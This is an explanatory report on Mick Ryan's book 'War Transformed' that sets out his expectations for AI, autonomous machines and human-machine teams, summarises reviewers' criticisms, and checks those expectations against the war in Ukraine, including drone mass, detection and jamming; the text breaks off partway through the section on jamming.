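# Mick Ryan's "War Transformed" (2022): its expectations for AI and autonomous weapons, and the war in Ukraine since

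## What does "War Transformed" argue, and what does it expect of AI and autonomous machines?

*War Transformed* is a book about the future of war by Mick Ryan, a retired major general of the Australian Army. The Naval Institute Press published it on 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ryan asks how artificial intelligence (AI), robots and other new technologies will change the way armed forces fight, and how those forces must change to benefit from them. He expects the machines to matter a great deal, but he thinks who wins will depend on people, ideas and institutions.

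Ryan served in the Army for 35 years. According to the Lowy Institute, the Australian think tank where he is now Senior Fellow for Military Studies, he deployed to East Timor, Iraq and southern Afghanistan and worked as a strategist on the US Joint Staff in the Pentagon. He spent much of his later career in military education. A reviewer for The Cove, the Army's professional development site, writes that he directed the Army's training and doctrine, and from 2018 to 2022 he ran the Australian Defence College. He retired three days after the invasion began. He also works as a strategy consultant to defence and security companies, which gives him a commercial interest when he writes about what armies should buy.

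In an interview after publication, FORCE's *There is a Need for More Integration of Knowledge*, Ryan said that teaching at the college had persuaded him that a book was needed that treated future war as "less a technology challenge, and more a challenge of human intellect and creativity". He wrote it for current and future military leaders, especially the junior officers and noncommissioned officers who had begun to debate their profession on blogs and social media. *War Transformed* has four chapters, on past revolutions and military change, on future war, on institutions and ideas, and on people, followed by a conclusion and an epilogue.

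### A level playing field

In the book's introduction, Ryan calls technology "largely a level playing field", meaning that the major powers and middle-sized countries such as Australia can mostly get similar equipment. If both sides can have the same drones and software, neither can count on them for victory. Ryan thinks the advantage has to come from new ideas about how to fight, new organisations to carry them out, and people with the training and education to make both work. He expects that combination to "prove decisive" in the wars of this century.

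One of Ryan's examples is Philip of Macedon. Greek armies already fought in the phalanx, a block of infantry behind a wall of shields. Philip gave his men six-metre pikes, combined this infantry with cavalry and light catapults, and had conquered the southern Greek states by 338 BC. His neighbours could have made longer pikes too. Ryan also draws on Andrew Marshall, for decades the Pentagon's chief long-range strategist, who wrote in 1993 that the most important competition was the intellectual one of finding the best concepts and organisational changes for existing technology.

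Ryan accepts that a new weapon can give one side a lead, but he calls such a lead "transient" (page 172), as quoted in Heather Venable's (2023) review of *War Transformed* for the US Air Force journal *Æther*. He lists technology with four other historical sources of advantage, geography, mass, time and intellect (page 169), and spends most of his effort on intellect, which he calls the "intellectual edge". Hoffman (2023), in another review of the book, reports that Ryan defines an institution's intellectual edge as its capacity to develop the varied talents of its members and use them to solve complex problems.

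Ryan's thesis depends on the field being level, which could change. If one country held a lead in military AI that its rivals could not copy for a decade, technology would matter much more than Ryan supposes, though his word "largely" leaves him some room. The thesis is also hard to test. Nearly every success with a new weapon involves somebody who had a good idea for using it, so a reader can credit almost any outcome to people and ideas. His narrower expectations about machines are easier to check against events.

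### What changes in war and what stays the same

Ryan distinguishes between war's enduring *nature* and its constantly changing *character*. He borrows the distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War*, still the standard work of military theory. War's nature is that human beings try to impose their will on each other, which produces friction, surprise and uncertainty. Its character is the weapons, methods and organisations with which they fight. Ryan opens the book with the clash between Indian and Chinese troops in June 2020, in which soldiers of two nuclear powers fought with clubs. Writing about Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine, he remarks that war "never really disposes of any old ideas or capabilities" (p. 81, quoted by Venable).

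To explain why he thinks the character of war is changing unusually fast, Ryan compares the present with three earlier industrial revolutions, each of which changed how societies produced things and then how they fought. His later essay *The future of war is here*, written for Engelsberg Ideas after the invasion of Ukraine, describes how new equipment came with new kinds of organisation. Steam transport and mass manufacture let armies travel further and campaign for longer, and the telegraph let commanders coordinate them. Armies then needed signals corps, supply units and staff colleges. The second industrial revolution led in the same way to air forces, armoured divisions and carrier fleets.

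In the introduction, Ryan describes the fourth industrial revolution as an "explosion of knowledge", which he attributes to the internet, computing power and algorithms that imitate some human thinking. He thinks the most important technologies will include AI, robotics, quantum technology, biotechnology, energy weapons, hypersonic missiles, space technology and 3D printing (page 42, according to Grondelski 2023, *War Transformed and White Sun War*). He bases his warning on armies that fell behind in earlier periods, from Prussia's in 1806 and Russia's in 1905 to France's in 1940 and Iraq's in 2003. These precedents make it plausible that armed forces will have to change, but they give little help with dates or quantities. For those, a reader has to turn to the trends.

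### The seven trends

On pages 82 to 84, by Venable's account, Ryan names seven trends in future warfare, none of which depends on a single technology:

- a new appreciation of time
- the battle of signatures
- new forms of mass
- more integrated thinking and action
- greater reliance on human-machine teams
- new ways of influencing a nation's population
- less dependence on vulnerable supply chains

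AI and autonomy play the largest part in four of the book's trends: time, signatures, mass and human-machine teams. Ryan's plainest explanations of how these trends work are in essays he wrote before and after the book. The later essays draw on the war in Ukraine, so he chose their examples with hindsight.

**Time.** Ryan borrows a scheme from Robert Leonhard, a theorist of manoeuvre warfare, who divides time in war into duration, frequency, sequence and opportunity. He expects duration and frequency to matter most. Western countries prefer short wars, and an opponent can exploit that by dragging one out. Frequency is the pace at which things happen. AI software that sorts intelligence and supports decisions increases it by shortening the time between noticing something and acting on it.

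Some strategists extend this idea to "hyperwar", fighting so fast that software makes nearly all the decisions and people hardly take part. Ryan does not go that far. He writes on page 88 that acting at the right time "will always be more important than acting at speed". A commander who attacks an hour before the reserves arrive, for example, gains nothing by being quick. On this view, fast software is useful partly because it gives people more time to think. Ryan later told FORCE that armed forces would have to work on several timescales at once: milliseconds for AI, seconds for hypersonic missiles and autonomous systems, and decades for rivalry with authoritarian states.

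**Signatures.** A signature is anything that lets an enemy detect a force. Engines give off heat and noise, radios emit signals, and a large headquarters has a recognisable look. Habits count too, because if an army always sets up its supply dumps the same way, the enemy knows what to look for. Each side therefore tries to reduce its own signature and detect the other's. Ryan expects AI to help with detection by making networked sensors better at distinguishing targets from their surroundings.

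Robots can also force a hidden enemy into view. In *Building a Future* (2017), an essay written for The Strategy Bridge more than four years before the book appeared, Ryan passes on an idea from Robert Scales, a retired American general. Scales's idea is to saturate an area with small autonomous machines so that the enemy has to move, and then find and strike whatever moves. The defence is to spread out. Ryan argues for greater dispersal in the book itself, according to *#WavellReviews 'War Transformed'*, a review on the British military website Wavell Room.

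**New forms of mass.** Mass is fighting power that comes from numbers, and for most of history it has depended on population and wealth. Ryan thinks cheap machines can make it depend less on both. In the 2017 essay he suggests that robots and AI could give countries with small, ageing or shrinking populations far more mass than they could otherwise raise. In the book he wants countries to prepare for mobilisation by developing new technologies and building "large quantities of them", a passage quoted in Rob Johnson's July 2022 review for Engelsberg Ideas, *The future of war*. Johnson takes him to mean that Western publics have less appetite for the mass call-ups of the twentieth century, so factories must supply the numbers that conscription once did. That requires political decisions, industrial capacity and public consent.

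The economic case for small drones is their low price. In 2017 Ryan put a good quadcopter at about $1,000 and wrote that an army could buy a million of them for the cost of one high-end helicopter. His arithmetic is wrong, because a million would cost $1 billion, far more than any helicopter. For $50 million an army would get 50,000. Ryan called the comparison simplistic, since the two machines do different jobs. Even with the corrected figure, he raises a real question about what a fleet or an armoured column does when the attacker can afford to lose thousands of drones. His answer, in the essay written after the invasion, is a mixed force with some expensive platforms and many small autonomous systems that units can adapt to different missions.

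Ryan's **human-machine teams** are people working with robots, software that helps them decide, or both. Grondelski reads the book as treating AI as a partner in war and no longer just a tool. John Reeve, reviewing the book for the Australian Naval Institute, says Ryan considers the ability to work with algorithms and robots one of the essential human capacities. The change goes well beyond equipment, and the Wavell Room reviewers quote Ryan as saying that career models, promotion, command and risk management "must all be transformed".

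In his boldest suggestion about machines, Ryan advocates a future in which pilots and infantry might disappear altogether, Johnson reports with some surprise. Johnson doubts it, because such machines depend on communications and control links that an enemy can attack, and he expects this weakness to keep people in the front line. Whether machines can replace these people depends largely on how independent the machines become. An army whose drones each need a pilot and a radio link for every flight still needs just as many pilots.

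The other three trends have less to do with AI. Integrated thinking and action means coordinating operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks with a government's non-military tools. The trend in influence reflects how far online campaigns now reach into foreign populations. Supply resilience means having secure sources of critical materials, manufactured goods and weapons, and the COVID-19 pandemic exposed weaknesses in that supply. Resilience also matters for mass, because an army that plans on losing thousands of drones has to be able to replace them.

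### Six propositions and an epilogue

Ryan closes the book with six propositions for armed forces preparing for future conflict. In Johnson's account they run as follows:

1. War and competition will remain human preoccupations.
2. Future military power is not just about the military.
3. Military institutions must win the "adaptation battle" at all levels.
4. Ethical and creative decisions, by people and by human-machine teams, will underpin military effectiveness.
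5. People are at the heart of all military advantage.
6. Armed forces must understand how others see war and competition.

Most of these are principles, and a soldier of an earlier century would have accepted several of them. The adaptation battle is the closest to a prediction about how a war will go. Enemies learn from each other while they fight, and Ryan expects the side that learns and changes faster to benefit. This follows from the level playing field, because when technical leads don't last long, an army needs a steady supply of new ones.

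Reeve reports that in the epilogue, "A changing nature of war?", Ryan rejects the view that robots and AI will alter war's nature and says they change only its character. Ryan had taken the same position in 2017. He repeated it to FORCE after the book's publication, with the small qualification that war would remain a human activity "for at least the foreseeable future". The position is partly a matter of definition. If the nature of war is a contest of human wills, machines do not change it as long as people decide to fight and bear the consequences, however few of them are on the battlefield.

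### The sharper forecast of 2018

Ryan had been far more definite four years earlier. In April 2018 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank in Washington, published his report *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (Ryan, 2018). Its summary described it as a "near certainty" that ground forces will employ tens of thousands of robots by the middle of the century and that AI will shape their commanders' decisions.

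A battlegroup is a combat force built around a battalion, usually with many hundreds of soldiers. In the report, Ryan wrote that a capable one in 2030 "may consist of" only 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots, or about ten robots per soldier. The passage appears in Breaking Defense's *Allies Must Develop Own Robots, Not Just 'Copy' US*. Each soldier might control a small fleet of ground and air machines.

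Ryan set out three kinds of teaming in an article that accompanied the report, Defense One's *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming* (2018):

- *Human with robot.* Machines take over "dull, dirty, and dangerous" work, such as vehicle repair and simple transport, and also serve in training and in combat.
- *Human with AI.* Sensors and communications deliver more information than people can absorb, and the human decision-maker is becoming the slowest part of the process. Software relieves the pressure by sorting the information and supporting the decision.
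- *Human augmentation.* Technology makes the soldiers themselves faster, stronger or smarter. Ryan's example is a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that applied neuroscience to speed up learning.

Ryan saw that the main practical difficulty is the severe mental load on an infantry soldier who has to look after several air and ground vehicles while fighting alongside other people. A soldier could not manage ten robots if each one needed steering. His forecast of the 2030 battlegroup is therefore at least as much about autonomy as about numbers, because it depends on machines that take tasks from a person but do most of their own navigating and probably much of their own searching.

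In the same article, Ryan gave armies five years for research, experiment and planning, followed by a period "to 2030 or so" for deciding, investing and shaping. He placed the large decisions, on the force's size, shape and training, early in the 2020s. That left armies less than ten years to buy the robots and teach soldiers to direct them. His forecast is tentative, however, since it describes only what "may" happen.

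Ryan was also more willing in 2018 than in the book to accept that the speed of war would take decisions away from people. He wrote that as AI developed, more and more functions would pass beyond human comprehension, and armed forces might have to delegate them to autonomous systems "out of necessity". That is close to the reasoning behind hyperwar, which he declined to embrace in the book. The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible, since an army might delegate missile defence, where milliseconds count, and leave the timing of an offensive to a general.

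Ryan told Breaking Defense that he did not favour a ban on weapons that choose their own targets ("I think that horse has bolted"), but that no country should field them until its people and elected representatives agreed that they were legal, ethical and effective. His precedent was the five-year moratorium on offensive military aircraft that diplomats agreed at The Hague in 1899. By 1907 governments had seen how aircraft might be useful to them, and they declined to renew the moratorium.

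### The ideas as fiction

In May 2023 Ryan published *White Sun War*, a novel about a failed Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan in 2028. Grondelski, who reviewed it together with *War Transformed*, treats the novel as an illustration of the earlier book. The Chinese force sends autonomous machines called "beetles" ahead of its troops. Some fly and some are amphibious, and they scout, clear obstacles and kill. Swarms of them find and destroy American and Taiwanese units. An American cavalry captain spends most of her time at screens inside an armoured vehicle, and soldiers burn to death in their vehicles after the enemy detects their signatures.

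The war in the novel ends after the Americans feed false storm-tracking data into the world's weather satellites, a typhoon catches the Chinese army unprepared, and the allies attack. The side with the better idea defeats the side with the striking robots, which fits the thesis of *War Transformed*. The novel shows what Ryan had in mind, but it isn't evidence that he was right, because he chose the ending himself and the book came out more than a year into the war in Ukraine.

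### Expectations that events can check

The Wavell Room reviewers complained that Ryan lists everything and commits himself to little, and parts of the argument are indeed untestable. For example, no battle could refute the claim that good timing matters more than speed, because anyone can say that a failed fast attack was badly timed. Six expectations are easier to test, five from the book and one, the most exact, from the 2018 report.

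| Expectation | Source and date | How specific | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of cheap autonomous machines become a new form of mass | Book, 2022 (Venable, pp. 82–84; Johnson) | Low: no quantity or date | Armies use cheap uncrewed systems in very large numbers, and these do much of the damage | They stay marginal beside guns, tanks and crewed aircraft |
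| Finding the enemy's signature and hiding one's own becomes a central contest | Book, 2022 (Venable, pp. 82–84) | Low to medium: a clear mechanism, no measure | Forces scatter, dig in and go silent because detection soon brings attack | Large units gather and move near the front without heavy loss |
| A technical lead is transient, so the faster learner gains | Book, 2022 (Venable, p. 172; Johnson) | Medium: a direction, no time span | Countermeasures blunt new weapons within weeks or months | One side keeps a decisive lead for years through a single technology |
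| AI becomes a partner in human-machine teams | Book, 2022 (Grondelski; Venable, pp. 82–84) | Low: "partner" has no threshold | Software takes on whole tasks, and armies reorganise units around it | People still steer nearly every machine, and AI does a few narrow jobs |
| Pilots and infantry might disappear | Book, 2022 (Johnson, no page) | Low: "might", no date | Machines hold ground and fly most missions with few people near the front | Armies still need infantry to take and hold ground |
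| A battlegroup of 250–300 soldiers has several thousand robots | CSBA report, 2018 (Breaking Defense) | High: numbers and a year (2030), softened by "may" | An army fields a unit near ten robots per soldier, with each soldier directing several | Robots are plentiful, but each needs its own operator or crew |

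## What did defence analysts praise and criticise in the book?

Reviewers in military journals mostly recommended *War Transformed*, valuing it more as a guide to a debate than as a set of forecasts. Frank Hoffman of the US National Defense University, reviewing it for Joint Force Quarterly, calls it a "valuable synthesis" and a good foundation for a course in security studies. He would add articles for depth on particular technologies, so he isn't recommending it as a source on AI. He finds Ryan's stress on human factors refreshing because American defence debates often concentrate on technology. He also describes Ryan's ideas about AI and human-machine teams as "forward leaning", which suggests that he sees no conflict between emphasising people and expecting a lot from machines.

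John Reeve thinks the intellectual strength of *War Transformed* is that Ryan refuses to explain military change by a single cause. Technology doesn't drive every change, so buying more of it can't solve every problem. Reeve adds that military revolutions sometimes need no new technology. Napoleon transformed war on land with existing technology, and Nelson arguably did the same at sea. Reeve offers this as a caveat, but it supports Ryan's case that ideas and organisation matter.

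Hoffman had also endorsed the book for its publisher, the Naval Institute Press, whose page for *War Transformed* carries a blurb in which he calls it a "must-read". In May 2022, the Wavell Room reviewers quoted a line from that blurb and attributed it to Hoffman's review, which did not appear until eight months later. The same press had published Hoffman's own book on how armed forces change during war in 2021. These ties meant he was hardly a detached reader, though his praise may be sincere.

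### Is the book a forecast?

The Wavell Room reviewers enjoyed the book and read it in two sittings, but complained that it represents "the median argument" and at times resembles an extended literature review. They wanted more of what they call second-order deductions. For example, if sensors make large headquarters easy to find, an army has to decide who will do their work and from where. They then call their own criticism unfair because Ryan deals with it in his introduction.

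In that introduction, which the publisher previewed as *People in Future Competition*, Ryan says he can supply "some but not all answers" and that the book should also pose questions. His model is Clausewitz, who, according to the historian Hew Strachan, never stopped questioning his own conclusions. The reviewer for The Cove goes further and says the book is "not a forecast or prediction". On this reading, Ryan describes the technologies that affect warfare and argues that armed forces should be ready to respond, which few officers would dispute. Grondelski, however, writes of Ryan's "predictions".

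Grondelski's reading is closer to the text. Ryan's core idea is about what "will prove decisive" in this century, and he says his second chapter will identify the continuities and changes "likely in future warfare". These are forecasts, though they give only a direction, without dates or quantities. A teacher can reasonably ask questions, but the answers Ryan does give should be more specific.

Hoffman explains that Ryan keeps his recommendations generic because he is writing for readers in many countries, who have to adapt them to their own circumstances. This makes the book more widely useful, but it also lets Ryan avoid the hardest decisions. Reeve thinks Frederick the Great's maxim that he who seeks to defend everything defends nothing also applies to building armed forces. An army that buys thousands of drones has to give up something else, and Ryan can't specify what in a guide for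 so many countries.

### Constant change and the education of officers

Heather Venable, in her review of *War Transformed*, likes Ryan's attention to continuity but doesn't think he reconciles it with his call for institutions to "spark" continuous change (pages 143 and 155). She warns that quality suffers when an institution is always changing. Ryan's distinction between the nature and character of war only partly answers her objection, because the head of a staff college couldn't use it to decide how much of the syllabus to replace each year, or to find out whether the last change worked before making the next one.

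Venable's complaint about education is more damaging because education was Ryan's own field. She finds no compelling examples of how he changed the Australian Defence College, particularly in preparing leaders to take advantage of AI. Ryan welcomes the online courses that spread during the pandemic, but she says he does not show that people learn more from them (page 203). He also wants officers to keep studying throughout their careers, and Venable asks how overworked officers can give this more than cursory attention on their weekends.

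Ryan does make proposals, which Hoffman lists as continuous learning programmes, technological education, guided self-study and specialised courses for an elite. Venable wanted evidence that they work. In his introduction, Ryan names professional education as an area where he might draw conclusions, and he says he worked hard to change the culture of learning in his own organisation. As the college's commander, he was unusually well placed to report what had and hadn't worked. The Cove's reviewer notes that he often uses historical examples in place of personal anecdotes. This keeps the book from becoming a memoir, but it also leaves out evidence that only Ryan could have supplied.

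Two of the reviews also question Ryan's treatment of multidomain operations, a Western approach to integrated action, which is one of his seven trends. The Wavell Room team wondered whether Ryan had "drunk the kool aid", since he presents these concepts as the logical next step although their value is still disputed. Venable points out that Ryan himself reports a Chinese assessment that the systems linking Western forces are a key weakness (page 143). A force that relies more on those links may give its enemy a better target. Venable thinks Ryan should have been as hard on multidomain operations as he is on other Western jargon, such as "grey zone".

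### The disappearing pilot

Rob Johnson, who directs Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, raises a similar worry about individual machines in his Engelsberg Ideas review, and it makes him doubt that pilots and infantry could disappear.

Ryan can reconcile the suggestion with his thesis if people remain "at the heart" of military advantage as designers, planners and commanders while machines take over the most exposed jobs. Johnson's objection is harder to answer, and he applies it to autonomous machines as well as remotely controlled ones. A drone that can navigate by itself doesn't need a constant radio link, but jamming can still stop its commander from giving it a new target or calling it back when civilians appear.

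In her review of *War Transformed* for the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute (2023), Nimra Fatima quotes Ryan as saying that autonomous weapons will dominate battlefields, "rendering human soldiers obsolete". The quotation is unreliable evidence of Ryan's views, because she gives no page number and it contradicts the book's thesis about people. She also describes his central argument as a fundamental transformation in the *nature* of war, a position he rejects in his epilogue.

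### Russia's battalion tactical groups

The Wavell Room reviewers also criticised Ryan's use of Russia's battalion tactical groups to support his case for spreading forces out. He said the groups had "proven to be highly resilient and quite deadly", but the reviewers thought the invasion had probably disproved this within three months. They saw an element of confirmation bias in the book and in Western thinking generally.

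A battalion tactical group is a battalion of infantry or tanks with enough other troops attached to fight semi-independently. Lester Grau and Charles Bartles describe the most common type in *Getting to Know the Russian Battalion Tactical Group*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It combines a battalion of motorised infantry with a tank company, a battalion of self-propelled howitzers, air defence, engineers and supply troops. Most groups have 700 to 800 people.

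The groups solved a staffing problem. Most Russian brigades were short of soldiers, many of their soldiers were one-year conscripts, and the law limited the use of conscripts in combat. A brigade could put its professional soldiers and best equipment into one or two groups and keep those ready to fight at short notice. Grau and Bartles think this was ideal for the earlier fighting in Donetsk and Luhansk, where Russia supported separatists. They argue that in a large war, battalions have to fight as parts of bigger formations.

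Ryan was one of many who rated the groups highly. According to the Atlantic Council's *Game Changers or Little Change* (2023), many observers had treated them as proof of what the new Russian Army had become. Most analysts had missed how few infantry the groups contained. Kofman and Lee show how this happened in *Not Built for Purpose* (2022). By official count, Russia had 66 groups in 2016 and 168 in August 2021. Over roughly the same period, the number of professional soldiers available to fill them rose only about 5 per cent, from 384,000 to 405,000 across the armed forces.

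Russia made up the difference by shrinking its units. Leaked and captured documents suggest that the army cut the official strength of a motorised infantry battalion from 461 or 539 people to about 345, and many battalions had only 230 to 280. At full strength, the new squad had seven soldiers, three of whom crewed the vehicle, leaving four to fight on foot. Many squads had only five or six soldiers in total. Tanks need infantry to keep enemy missile teams away, especially in towns. Without enough infantry, Russian armour was vulnerable to ambush by small Ukrainian teams with portable anti-tank missiles. Kofman and Lee write that "the hardware was there, but the people were not," and admit that they too had underestimated how brittle the force was.

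In 2021, the Hungarian infantry officer Márk Takács called Russia's battalion tactical groups formidable as long as they kept the initiative. In *Describing the Major Features of the Russian Battalion Tactical Group* (2023), he retracts his earlier view that a fast, rigid style of command might suit soldiers with simple training. He writes that once Ukrainian ambushes upset the plan, junior commanders had too little freedom to change it, and poor communications slowed new orders. By his account, no group was still fit for combat after six months. British Defence Intelligence judged on 29 November 2022, in an update published by the Kyiv Post, that Russia had probably largely stopped using the groups over the previous three months. It blamed their lack of infantry and the practice of dividing the artillery among them, which wasted Russia's advantage in guns.

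It is less clear how much of this was the concept's fault. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare analyst, told Newsweek, in comments RUSI republished, that Russia's military culture and poor training were as much to blame. Kofman and Lee add that some units fought as whole regiments or brigades, so 2022 was not a clean test of independent groups. Ryan judged the concept more harshly, writing in a later essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The misfortunes of war*, that undermanned units on the road to Kyiv had "thoroughly shredded" it. He attributes the earlier confidence in Russia's military reforms to "many Western analysts", and his praise of the groups suggests that he had shared some of it.

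The example fails, but dispersal itself worked rather well in the first months of the war. Johnson describes Ukrainian troops fighting in small, mobile groups, partly to avoid Russian firepower, and compares them to the Finns who cut up Soviet columns in 1939. Ryan's error was to trust a record that presumably came from much smaller operations. Kofman and Lee warn that what an army can do with ten battalions in a limited war may not work with more than a hundred in a big one. Similarly, a robot unit that does well in an exercise may not do well in a large war.

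### The first months in Ukraine

Early reviewers tended to see the invasion as support for Ryan's arguments. The Cove's reviewer wrote that Ryan's assertions had "held true" so far, because technology had not been decisive, surprise had remained a feature of war, and a motivated force had prevailed over a larger and better-resourced one. Vaibhav Kullashri, in India's CLAWS Journal in winter 2022, agreed about technology and surprise. Johnson concluded that the human factors had mattered most, as Ryan had warned.

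The evidence for that reading is mixed. Russia was the larger country, but Takács concludes that its invasion force was smaller than the Ukrainian military, so part of Ukraine's success may have come from having more troops. Takács also credits years of Western training, which he says aimed to build a core of good noncommissioned officers and give junior leaders more freedom. Kofman and Lee doubt the point about noncommissioned officers, because Ukraine's corps of them was "at best nascent" when the war began. Both accounts allow that Ukrainian determination may have mattered, but they disagree about how much the kind of professional development that Ryan recommends contributed.

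Johnson acknowledges that Ukraine's resistance would have been less effective without advanced anti-tank and air defence weapons. Western surveillance helped its forces find the enemy, and Western long-range missiles and artillery contributed to its successes in mid-2022. Takács says soldiers could learn to use the Western anti-tank missiles in less than a week, although the missiles threatened every Russian armoured vehicle. This is awkward for Ryan's thesis, which relies heavily on long education. Ryan can reply that he never dismissed technology, and that getting weapons from allies supports his proposition that military power is "not just about the military". But Ukraine had these weapons because other governments chose to send them, so its ability to match Russia's equipment depended on those governments.

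Reeve thought Ryan's picture of future war relied on professional warriors and left little room for massed citizen forces, though he suspected that Ryan might be right. In March 2022, local civilians and territorial defence volunteers helped a Ukrainian brigade hold off elite Russian airborne troops for several weeks at Moschun, north-west of Kyiv. Ryan himself describes the battle in *The misfortunes of war* and treats it as the point at which the Russian campaign to take Kyiv finally failed.

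## Has Ukraine borne out the expectations about cheap drones, detection and adaptation?

Ryan expected cheap machines to become a new form of mass, detection to become a central contest, and the side that learns faster to gain an advantage. After nearly five years of war in Ukraine, he looks right about mass and detection. The record on learning is less clear, because both armies learned quickly and neither has won.

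### Cheap drones as mass

Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre by Oleksandra Molloy, an Australian-Ukrainian specialist in uncrewed systems. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot usually flies into its target while watching its camera feed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives totals for the years between. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine has made 8–9 million FPV drones this year*, published in Ukrainian in November 2026, has the latest estimate.

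The Russian figures come from Ukrainian intelligence. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in May 2026 that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPVs that year (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). Ukraine's General Staff said this was 3 million more than Russia made the previous year (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), which implies that Russia made a little over 4 million in 2025.

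| Year | Ukraine | Russia (Ukrainian estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 drones | – |
| 2023 | 800,000 drones | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million drones | – |
| 2025 | at least 4 million drones; 4.5 million FPVs by Molloy's count | a little over 4 million FPVs |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPVs expected | 7.3 million FPVs planned |

These numbers are rough because some cover all drones and others only FPVs, and officials often quote what factories could make. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of 10 million drones a year, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, while a deputy defence minister had planned for 7 million. Deliveries are a better guide to what soldiers receive. The state procurement agency's deliveries in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's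 drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. On any of these counts, Ukraine has passed the million quadcopters Ryan imagined in 2017.

The best-known claim about the drones' effect dates from 26 January 2026, when Zelensky said that they were destroying more than 80 per cent of enemy targets. The President of Ukraine (2026) also put the number of targets hit by drones in 2025 at nearly 820,000. Of the 819,737 hits that year, 240,000 were on personnel and 29,000 on heavy equipment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025*. Ukraine counts the hits itself. Drone units film their strikes, and the hits are confirmed from video in DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *30,000 enemy military personnel eliminated and record Shahed UAV shootdowns* (2026). Units earn points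 for each hit and can exchange them for drones and other equipment in an online market.

Video makes it hard to invent a hit, but a hit isn't always a kill, and units that earn equipment by reporting hits will report as many as they can. The count also covers only drone hits, so nobody can use it to calculate drones' share of all losses.

The best outside evidence on how many casualties drones cause comes from Rob Lee, who wrote the study of Russia's undermanned battalions with Michael Kofman. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, Lee said he had asked more than 15 Ukrainian battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what proportion of casualties drones caused. The most common answer was 80 per cent, and the range was 75 to 95. One brigade commander thought artillery had caused 90 per cent in the summer of 2023. Lee considers 80 per cent a decent estimate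 but warns that commanders don't see every casualty, and that artillery contributes by stripping away the trees that hide soldiers from drones. His sources are also all Ukrainian. Still, they were describing their own sectors, and such a large change in two years is probably real.

Ukrinform's *Defence forces have hit over 2 million enemy targets with drones this year* (2026) reported that by 19 November Ukraine had recorded more than 2 million drone hits in 2026, including 257,000 in October, almost four times the monthly average for 2025. Ukraine planned to widen the points scheme in 2026, which may account for some of the rise.

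Ukraine needs so many drones partly because a single one often fails. Lee describes a brigade that used more than 60 FPVs against two "turtle tanks", which carry improvised outer armour. The drones didn't stop even the first tank, which broke down when its gearbox exploded.

At sea, Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the invasion, so it attacked Russia's Black Sea Fleet with small uncrewed boats full of explosives. Operators steer them remotely, and several attack together so that some get past the guns. In February and March 2024 these boats sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov*. Ukrainian missiles had already sunk the flagship *Moskva* in 2022 and struck the fleet's headquarters in Sevastopol in 2023. The attacks drove much of the fleet east to Novorossiysk, and Ukraine reopened a shipping route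 along its western coast. Ukraine's success with almost no navy is close to what Ryan meant by mass that depends less on wealth.

On land, that part of his argument has held up less well. Russia has more people and more money, and by Ukraine's estimates it makes about as many FPV drones as Ukraine does. Most of these drones also still have human pilots, so they are not yet the mass of autonomous systems that Ryan had in mind.

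### Detection and dispersal

In 2022, large, stationary targets were the easiest to find. Russian headquarters occupied obvious buildings, with aerials on the roof, vehicles outside and steady radio traffic. That summer the United States supplied HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers whose guided rockets reach about 80 kilometres, and Ukraine used them against headquarters and ammunition depots. Russia moved many of these out of range and split up its stores. Some units were slow to learn, and on New Year's Day 2023 rockets destroyed a building full of newly mobilised soldiers in Makiivka. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged 89 deaths and blamed soldiers for using their mobile phones.

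By 2025, drones were watching individual soldiers. According to Lee, Russian infantry often advance one or two at a time, and some walk 10 kilometres past the supposed front line, which has made maps of the front less reliable. Earlier assaults used groups of 30 to 50, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukrainian drone crews often walk the last two or three kilometres to their positions, carrying everything, and night bomber drones have made Russia keep its tanks further back. Some Ukrainian infantry have orders not to shoot at Russians who cross their positions unless they must, presumably because firing would give them away. Both armies listen to soldiers' phone calls home, and some commanders lie to their own troops about their destination so that the calls mislead the enemy.

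Dispersal also helps to explain why drones cause so many of the casualties. It makes little sense to fire artillery at one man, but an FPV or a quadcopter with a grenade is well suited to such a target. Lee says artillery is still the main killer when troops attack on foot in large groups. He was told that North Korean soldiers who attacked in platoons in Russia's Kursk region lost heavily to Ukrainian artillery and switched to smaller squads. The 80 per cent figure therefore applies to troops who have already dispersed, and might be different in a war of larger formations.

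Surprise has become rare but is still possible. Before Ukraine invaded Kursk in August 2024, its brigade commanders signed non-disclosure agreements, and most of the soldiers thought they were going to defend the border. Russia had few drones in the area. Lee calls the invasion the last real breakthrough by either side. Like the hiding infantry, it fits Ryan's trend, since he expected armies to both avoid and deceive the enemy's sensors. This trend has held up best of his broad expectations.

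### From jamming to fibre-optic cable

The FPV shows how quickly one side can lose a technical lead. An ordinary FPV depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Lee recalls that in early 2023 the drones were immature, and crews had so few usable frequencies that those flying close together interfered with each other. As the drones improved, both armies jammed them by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming cuts off the pilot's video or controls, often in the last seconds of flight, when the drone is low and its signal is weakest.

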